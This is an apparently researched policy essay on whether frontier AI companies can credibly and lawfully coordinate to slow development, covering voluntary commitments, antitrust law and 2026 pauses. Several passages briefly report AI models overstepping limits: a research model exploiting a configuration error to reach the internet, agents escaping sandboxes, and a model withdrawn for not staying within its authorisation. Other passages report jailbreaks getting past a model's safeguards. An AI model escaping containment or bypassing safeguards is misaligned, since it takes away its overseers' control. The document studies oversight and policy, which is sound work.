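Legal power achieves little if regulators don't use it in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision and found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and, when they did find problems, had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

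The nuclear industry is a closer comparison, because its companies created the inspector themselves. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and grade each plant. INPO can't shut down a reactor, and it keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly.

Joseph Rees explained INPO's influence in his 1994 history, *Hostages of Each Other*. The utilities believed that another serious accident at any plant could ruin all of them, so each had a reason to care about the others' safety practices. Their chief executives learned one another's grades at private meetings, which made a poor grade embarrassing. The industry's insurer also used INPO's assessments, which gave utilities a financial reason to improve.

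Even so, INPO needed a regulator behind it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the company changed its leadership.

Frontier developers have part of what made INPO work. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which is close to how the utilities felt after Three Mile Island. But most utilities sold electricity in separate regions and lost nothing by helping each other. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and no regulator can shut down a company that ignores its evaluators. Evaluators without a regulator behind them have to rely more on publicity, so the right to publish matters more for METR than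 it would for a bank examiner.

### What the White House accord requires

The September accord could have supplied some of the missing authority, but it relies on the companies to police themselves. Its full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, under which each company must:

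- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports.

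The signatories also accepted that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. It also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. None of its four commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models.

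The audit commitment is also weaker than it looks, because the auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer with modest controls would pass if they worked as designed. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, which is plausible, but they do not fulfil the stronger promise Altman made 17 days before the signing.

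The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* relays an argument that the Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that break public commitments. The commission polices deceptive business practices, so this would work best against a company that falsely claimed to have had an audit, and much less well against one that had carried out a feeble audit and described it honestly.

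### How companies kept their 2023 promises

An earlier set of White House commitments provides the best data on whether such promises work. Fifteen companies signed them in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents for evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about 76% of the scores, and settled the rest by discussion.

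The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. Scores also varied widely between promises.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
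| Use a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Have outsiders and staff attack their models in all the risk areas listed | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand what AI can and cannot do | 0 |

Companies were best at keeping promises that also served their business, such as reporting what their models can do, which is also advertising. Joining a forum takes little effort, and every company met that promise through a consortium organised by the US government. Far fewer could show that they had passed on information about risks.

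The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues give an average score of 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, and the scores they list for individual companies fit the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero. These scores may understate the companies' security, because a company that describes its defences in detail helps thieves get past them. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

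The scores therefore cover only what companies could show, which is less than what they did. They also do not indicate whether a company changed its behaviour because of the promise. The researchers were fairly generous, since they gave credit for a constructive step even if the company had also done something that contradicted it. They criticised the White House for not creating a way to monitor what the companies did, and recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success. The 2026 accord at least adds an external auditor, but does not specify what evidence would count.

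Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded in July 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for non-members. The forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. But its members might have scored almost as well without it, because they are also among the richest developers and the White House wrote the commitments with companies like them in mind.

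Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. For its first published evaluation, the institute worked with its British counterpart to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the institute found that people could get around the model's safeguards and obtain answers it should have refused. The agreement was voluntary, so the institute could report this weakness but could not require Anthropic to fix it before releasing the model.

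### The Seoul commitments and a test between rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would define the levels of risk that the company considered intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

Most of the largest developers met the deadline for publishing their frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had released theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed in February 2025. Musk's xAI published only a draft that month and finished it in August.

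This promise was easy to check because it had a deadline and anyone could see whether a company had published. The promise to hold back dangerous models was much harder to check, because each company set its own limits and decided whether it had passed them. Anthropic now lists the steps it has taken to meet its voluntary commitments, including getting an accredited certificate for how it manages AI. The certificate is evidence that its procedures are orderly, but not that it would be willing to hold back a dangerous model.

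In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI called this a first-of-its-kind joint evaluation. A competitor is in some ways an ideal inspector, because it understands the technology and has no reason to overlook faults.

Each company found strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned as its own, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially when people tried to misuse them. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, OpenAI found that Claude models generally respected the order of priority among instructions but were less good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

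Neither company tested the other's newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out after the tests. An agreement to slow down would require checking models even earlier in their development, and a company has good reason not to show those to its closest rival. A third party is a more realistic choice to check them.

### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* alleged that Anthropic had not kept its promise to define ASL-4 by then.

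Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy defined the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for early warning signs, which were still missing. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document on its website, though few people would have found it there.

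The October 2024 revision of Anthropic's policy still contained a promise to wait. If a model came close to certain dangerous capabilities, such as giving significant help with a biological weapon, Anthropic would delay its release until it had contained the risk, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the safeguards it required of itself if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

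In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy puts more weight on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

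The change fits the logic of a stag hunt. A company that stops alone may lose its position without making the world much safer, so it promises to stop only if it has a significant lead. But if the few months that usually separate the leading American labs do not count as a significant lead, companies will seldom meet that condition, and least often when the race is closest. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made almost the opposite promise, to stop competing if another suitable project was ahead.

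Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down since then, announcing a six-week delay in November while its rivals were free to continue. The old pledge could have stopped development until the safeguards were ready, whereas this delay is planned to end in January. This suggests that a company may accept a short delay of known length more readily than an open-ended one, even without a promise from anyone else.

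Anthropic was entitled to change its policy because it had made the promise to nobody in particular. In an agreement between rivals, that freedom would be a serious weakness. If each company could rewrite its own part whenever competition intensified, the others could not safely rely on it. A usable agreement would need a notice period or a rule that no company can change the terms alone.

### Which promises companies kept

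Companies mostly kept promises that put them at little disadvantage to their rivals and produced something outsiders could see. They published frameworks, reported what their models could do and joined forums. OpenAI and Anthropic's joint test took more effort, but it applied to both companies equally and covered only models that were already publicly available.

Companies were worse at keeping promises that required them to reveal secrets or hold back while competitors advanced. Few could show that they had shared information about risks with government or protected their model weights, and Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. OpenAI's evaluators have much less access than Altman promised.

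Anthropic's agreement with METR is the main exception, because it exposes sensitive work and gives an outsider the final say over most of what it publishes. Amodei had described the access publicly in enough detail for people to notice if METR didn't get it. But Altman's promise was just as clear, so clarity was not enough to ensure that a promise was kept. Anthropic had also staked its reputation on the idea, which may have made backing out more damaging for it than for OpenAI.

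Keeping a promise to slow down would mean deliberately giving up progress, and the record gives little reason to expect companies to do that on their own. They would be more likely to keep the promise if it had a fixed length and applied to all of them at once, and if someone they could not dismiss checked a few dates and records. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and could in principle tell each whether the other was complying. Neither company has announced that it will give METR that job.

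## Whether competition law allows an agreement to slow down

If METR told Anthropic and OpenAI whether each was keeping to a slower pace, the companies could trust each other more. But the arrangement would also be evidence that they had agreed to slow down. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, tends to forbid agreements between rivals to compete less, even when the rivals have good reasons.

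### What Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that the companies made an agreement and that the agreement was unreasonable.

An unwritten understanding between rivals can be an illegal agreement, even if none of them acts on it. But a company that decides alone to slow down has not agreed to anything, and neither has a rival that notices and decides to do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint that showed only that companies had behaved alike.

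A public offer to slow down if others do is harder to classify. In a June essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses that essay as a possible step towards a coordinated pause. On its own, the essay is an opinion about policy, but rivals' later conduct could change how a court saw it. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent one letter to eight film distributors, naming them all, and asked each to restrict how cheaper cinemas showed its films. They largely complied. The Supreme Court had no direct proof that the distributors had talked to one another, but it found a conspiracy because each knew the plan depended on the others.

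One sentence in OpenAI's charter says that OpenAI would stop competing with a rival project and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but it could hardly start assisting the project without the rival's consent. Felstead thinks any terms the two worked out might amount to an illegal agreement to restrict output.

Once there is an agreement, courts usually judge it in one of two ways. They treat price fixing, dividing up customers and restricting output as illegal *per se*, meaning they condemn such agreements without asking about their purpose or actual effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to first show substantial harm to competition. The companies can answer by showing that the agreement benefits competition, and the plaintiff can then argue that they could have got the same benefits in a less restrictive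 way. Courts sometimes take a "quick look" instead, when anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see that an arrangement harms customers.

Most plaintiffs fail at the first step of the rule of reason, whereas plaintiffs in a *per se* case have nearly won once they prove the agreement. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst cases as crimes, with up to ten years in prison for individuals. State attorneys general and customers can also sue, even if federal officials do not object to the agreement, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

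### Why safety is a weak defence

A cartel typically raises prices by having each member produce less. AI developers that agreed to slow down would likewise release fewer or weaker models than if they had kept competing. Their motive would be different, but motive doesn't matter under the *per se* rule.

The companies would therefore first have to persuade a court to use the rule of reason. Courts sometimes do this for an unfamiliar kind of arrangement, or when a product could not exist unless competitors cooperated. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court used it to judge limits on televised college football, because teams have to agree on some rules to play at all, though it still struck down the limits. AI developers could fairly argue that no court has seen an agreement like theirs, but not that their product depends on it, since they already sell models without one.

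Even under the rule of reason, developers who agreed to slow down would have to contend with *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so a defendant could not ask a court to decide otherwise.

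The case for pacing is similar, since it rests on the claim that competition makes companies move faster than is safe. Felstead suggests that courts might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But harm to people who aren't customers doesn't set AI apart from engineering, since the people who cross a badly designed bridge didn't hire the engineer either. The difference is the scale of the possible disaster, and the 1978 decision makes no exception for very large dangers.

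A company can still defend an agreement on safety grounds if it presents safety as a benefit to competition. Customers can't easily tell which of two models is more likely to deceive them, so a shared test might help them choose. This argument would be a good defence of the test, but not of an agreement to delay a model that customers want.

### Two cases against carmakers

Governments have previously accused companies of jointly slowing a technology. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over devices that reduce air pollution from cars. As smog worsened in Los Angeles in the 1950s, the companies had agreed to cooperate on research and share their patents without royalties.

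The department alleged that they used this cooperation to keep any of them from getting ahead. According to its complaint, they agreed to fit new devices only on dates they had all accepted, and in 1964 they agreed to hold back exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. California then approved devices made by independent companies, which allowed it to require controls a year earlier. The carmakers soon found that they could fit their own controls to their 1966 models.

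The companies settled the case that autumn without a trial or an admission of guilt. They promised to license existing patents free of charge and not to conspire to delay pollution controls. No court therefore ruled on whether an agreement to slow technical progress is illegal *per se*, so the case is better evidence of how prosecutors saw such an agreement than of how judges would rule on one.

The European case went further, and in July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. All three had the technology to cut harmful nitrogen oxides by more than the law required. At regular technical meetings from 2009 to 2014, they agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and how far a car should go between refills, and reached an understanding about how much fluid an average car would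 use. Each could then be confident that the others would not try to sell much cleaner cars.

The companies had not fixed prices, and the Commission described the decision as its first against a cartel based solely on restricting technical development. It reduced the fines by 20% because the issue was new. It objected to the companies' agreement on how clean the cars would be, but told them that other parts of their cooperation had been acceptable, including a common design for the filler neck and joint work on dosing software.

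AI developers have a more sympathetic case than the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public. The developers would be holding back one they think endangers it. That difference might matter a great deal to a prosecutor deciding whether to sue, but it would matter less under Article 101, the European Union's rule on agreements between companies, which expressly covers those that "limit or control" technical development.

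Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing, because it had revealed the cartel. The US Justice Department also offers leniency to the first member of a cartel to come forward. Each company in an illegal pact to slow AI would therefore have another reason to break it, since the first to report the others could escape the worst penalties.

European law leaves more room for public benefits. Article 101 permits a restrictive agreement if it brings improvements that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 1999, the Commission let companies that made more than 90% of the washing machines sold in Europe agree to phase out their least efficient models, and counted the benefit to the environment. An agreement to stop selling the least safe AI models would resemble that one. A limit on all frontier models would be harder to fit into the exception,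 because it would also stop products that were better in every way customers care about.

### From sharing data to limiting training

The four agreements below would all have safety as their purpose, but they would carry very different legal risks.

Sharing data on dangerous behaviour is the safest kind of agreement under competition law. OpenAI could tell Anthropic how its agents escaped a sandbox while keeping its next release date secret. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The next year, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act exempted such sharing from antitrust law. Details of a software vulnerability fit that exemption well, but a finding that a model lies to its users probably does not.

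Outside the exemption, most exchanges of safety research would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. The risk rises if companies also share release dates, prices or customers' plans. Access to a rival's unreleased model is risky too, because the visiting company might work out what the rival will sell next. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. In April 2026, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said his team monitors collaboration in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He declined to discuss reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

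A common testing standard is also fairly safe if it covers only how to test. The risk increases if the companies agree on what happens to a model that fails, because the standard may then keep products off the market, or if they write a standard that shuts out a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had recruited more than 200 people to vote to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical safety code, and the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to what they did. A small developer might make a similar complaint about a test that only the largest companies could afford to run.

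An agreed delay of releases is probably the riskiest of the four, because competitors would be agreeing not to sell finished models that customers are waiting for. It also comes closest to what the Justice Department alleged in 1969. Anthropic's delay to its next model doesn't raise this problem because the company made the decision alone. If Google had promised Anthropic the same delay in return, a court could treat that promise as an output restriction, even if the schedule were identical.

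An agreed limit on training would prevent products from being created, so the companies could argue that they had not withheld anything from customers. A court might find this unfamiliar enough to use the rule of reason. But Felstead counts development as output, and the case against the carmakers concerned the pace of development as much as sales. Holland & Knight, a law firm, notes that companies could limit computing power, the nature of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI, and that each raises its own antitrust issues. The waiting period that Amodei proposes would still be a promise between competitors to improve their products more slowly, but it may be the easiest to defend, since a company could sell its new model at once and would only have to keep it out of capability research.

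In one version of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement between developers, especially if the auditor is independent and its tests leave no room for discretion. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Courts can also treat separate contracts with a common partner as a single agreement if the companies knew they were all taking part.

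Firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a slowdown dependable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement. A vague understanding is legally safer, though a company can't count on its rivals to keep it.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Customers sued before the developers had announced any binding limit. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) gives the filing date as 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini brought the case in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

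The plaintiffs claim that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on 12 September, when the heads of the other three developers publicly agreed with Amodei. They trace the deal back to the July statement by the companies' employees (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say slower progress harms them by making a subscription worth less. They also argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). This argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

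The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. Such an objection would have had little chance of succeeding, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition.

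The case looks weak on the public record. Musk's "Dario is right" is an endorsement, but it does not commit him to a speed or a date. Amodei had also written that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help, which suggests that the companies had not yet agreed on them. Subscribers would have trouble showing a loss when Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay. Private messages might contain stronger evidence, though. If a judge lets the claims proceed, the plaintiffs could demand records of the safety talks that OpenAI says it has been having with Anthropic and Google.

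So far, the court has been dealing with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself. That ruling did not decide whether the companies had agreed to slow down.

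By contrast, non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company in a California state court on 12 November, seeking to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control (Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

### Legal ways to slow down

Companies can already slow down independently, and this may be more effective than it seems. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model need no contract because each can watch the other and respond. Lawyers would call this tacit coordination, and courts have generally held that it does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act without an agreement.

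But if two real companies arranged to open their training records to each other, they would be making an agreement again. Each would take less legal risk by publishing its own schedule and safety conditions without asking anything in return. Anthropic's 14-day rule for new models works this way, although rivals still have to take its word for when training ended.

Companies doing joint research can use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and widened in 1993. It guarantees that a court will judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government in advance, the act also limits plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks jointly designing safety tests or exchanging technical benchmarks would probably qualify.

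The Act probably would not protect an agreement to slow down, because it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of participants' products. It also excludes most agreements that restrict what other research participants may do, which a limit on training is meant to do. The Act protects bodies that develop standards but not the companies that take part in them, so running one would not protect frontier developers. Felstead proposes that Congress allow pauses linked to particular dangers, as long as they are transparent, time-limited and open to review.

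A company can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review, and the department can reply that it does not currently intend to sue. Reviews can be quick in an emergency. In 2020, the department promised answers within seven days on projects related to Covid-19, and that July it cleared six drug companies to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments. But those companies wanted to produce more, which is much easier to approve than an agreement to produce less. A favourable reply also would not prevent customers or state attorneys general from suing.

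New guidelines would help more companies at once. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, saying they were outdated. The old guidelines included "safety zones" in which officials would presume a collaboration was lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered research projects if at least three independent efforts could serve as close substitutes.

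These zones suit a small group of companies that faces plenty of outside competition, whereas an agreement to slow AI works best if almost every company joins. Copying the old text would therefore do little to help such an agreement. By June, the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work by AI developers. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when officials would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Even then, a judge in a private case could disagree with the officials.

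An exemption passed by Congress would be firmer. Felstead favours the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, a draft by the Law Reform Institute modelled on the exemption for cybersecurity. It would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a risk from a frontier model, but the government could still seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct. The draft would remove most doubts about incident reports and shared tests. A promise to stop training is much less clearly "information or assistance", so companies that wanted to agree on pace would need broader wording.

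The president cannot set the Sherman Act aside, and informal approval by officials does not exempt an agreement from it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about and encouraged their scheme to support prices, and they lost. The White House accord would therefore not protect its signatories if they used their meetings to agree to slow down.

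The Defense Production Act comes closer to a waiver. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision, and gives them a legal defence against antitrust claims if they follow the approved terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. But officials would have to treat slower AI development as a matter of national defence, and President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

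Direct regulation would avoid the competition-law problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days before using a new model for capability research, they could all do so without an agreement among themselves. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### What the companies and officials want

Anthropic asked for clearer rules on safety cooperation as early as 2024. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government should mediate or at least enable talks between companies, and would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The companies' requests seem to have grown within weeks. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated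 slowdown.

OpenAI took a different position in September. Altman said companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin giving people confidence in safety (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

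| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | The government should mediate or grant a narrow waiver; some useful forms of pacing need its support |
| Altman and Lehane, OpenAI | Safety work between companies can start without an exemption |
| Felstead | Congress and regulators should protect defined safety work, including some pauses, but not exempt AI companies in general |
| Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC | Everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption |
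| Lina Khan, former chair of the FTC | Existing laws already cover dangerous or defective products |
| Stanley Woodward, Justice Department | Existing rules allow some coordination; developers with concerns can have a meeting |
| Jonathan Kanter, former head of the department's antitrust division | Companies need not coordinate to make safe products, and legitimate safety work is already legal |

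CNA's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion. Woodward, the third most senior official in the Justice Department, was more open. He said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to deal with AI, and that nobody from the companies had yet contacted his office (Nylen (2026), in *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*).

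Woodward, Kanter and OpenAI broadly agree that developers can already work together on some safety problems. Amodei raises the harder question of whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop AI. Mondaq, comparing the officials' remarks, points out that the 2014 guidance does not necessarily settle questions of development pace or release timing. Nobody in the table who has enforced antitrust law has said that an agreed slowdown would be legal.

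Kanter is right that a company can make its own product safe without consulting a competitor, though it may fall behind by taking the time. The laws Khan mentions could make careless companies pay for the damage they cause, but would do much less about a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

Ferguson has reason to be wary, because an exemption combined with costly regulation could protect the largest developers from newcomers. He also judges competition partly by speed, which Amodei wants to reduce. In August he cited near-weekly model releases as evidence of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If developers agreed to release models less often, he would lose that evidence and have grounds to suspect a cartel, even if the models became safer.

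## Rivals, investors and governments outside an agreement

An agreement that competition law allowed would still bind only the companies that joined it. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down together, Google, SpaceXAI or a Chinese developer could carry on. Once one of them caught up, the frontier would advance at its old speed. The number of companies an agreement must cover therefore depends on how far behind the others are.

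### How much time the leaders could buy

Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Older independent estimates are similar. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models, including American ones, were about 3 months behind the best models of any kind. These gaps may have widened since. Alberto, of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up.

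Suppose the leaders are L months ahead and slow to a fraction s of their normal speed, while everyone else continues at the leaders' old speed. The nearest outsider catches up after L/(1 − s) months.

| Lead over the nearest outsider | Time to lose it if the leaders stop | At half speed | At 80% of normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |
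| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |

When the outsider catches up, the frontier is L months behind where it would otherwise have been, however sharply the leaders slowed. Slowing gently spreads the same delay over a longer period. On Amodei's figures, an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic alone might therefore delay the frontier by about three months, and one that covered every leading American company might delay it by 6 to 12.

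If the leaders slow down, however, their followers may slow down too. Followers learn from published methods, and some train their models on the answers of better models, a practice called distillation. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder. But a company outside the agreement could speed up by hiring researchers who were frustrated working at a slower one.

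Some companies that could compete for the lead seem to be in no hurry. According to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon were comfortable in August with others leading at the frontier. Each company has invested heavily in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it profits from the leaders' success. Microsoft and Amazon might try harder to catch up if the leaders stopped advancing.

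### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are an example of a company slowing down without an agreement. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical hacking abilities, and it paused some work and slowed the model's development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in as a further reason for caution.

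By then, OpenAI had stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety in the meantime. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, so the delay to Astra can't have been very long.

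For a few weeks, rivals seemed to be slowing down too. Siegler wrote on 19 August that the frontier was "sort of paused" without any formal agreement, and that Anthropic had also held models back. This might have been informal mutual restraint, but Siegler also relayed less flattering explanations, including that the companies wanted to control their spending before going public or had run out of computing power. The lull was over by late September, when both companies had released new flagship models.

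OpenAI's next pause was broader but shorter. It began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and internal use of them for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape its sandboxes. They found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training without internet access.

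Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after this pause began. It must have prepared the launch well before then, so it was not trying to exploit OpenAI's pause, but the release shows that a rival can keep to its own schedule while another developer pauses. OpenAI also decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic's Mythos 5.2.

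OpenAI therefore had no new flagship to sell for several weeks, but it did not obviously fall behind its rivals. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the new Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. That is OpenAI's own comparison on one benchmark, but it suggests that a company can recover from a pause of this length.

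Rivals would have found it hard to match the pause. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A competitor that stopped when OpenAI did and waited for the announcement to restart would have paused about three weeks longer. Companies that want to slow down together need to tell each other promptly when they start again.

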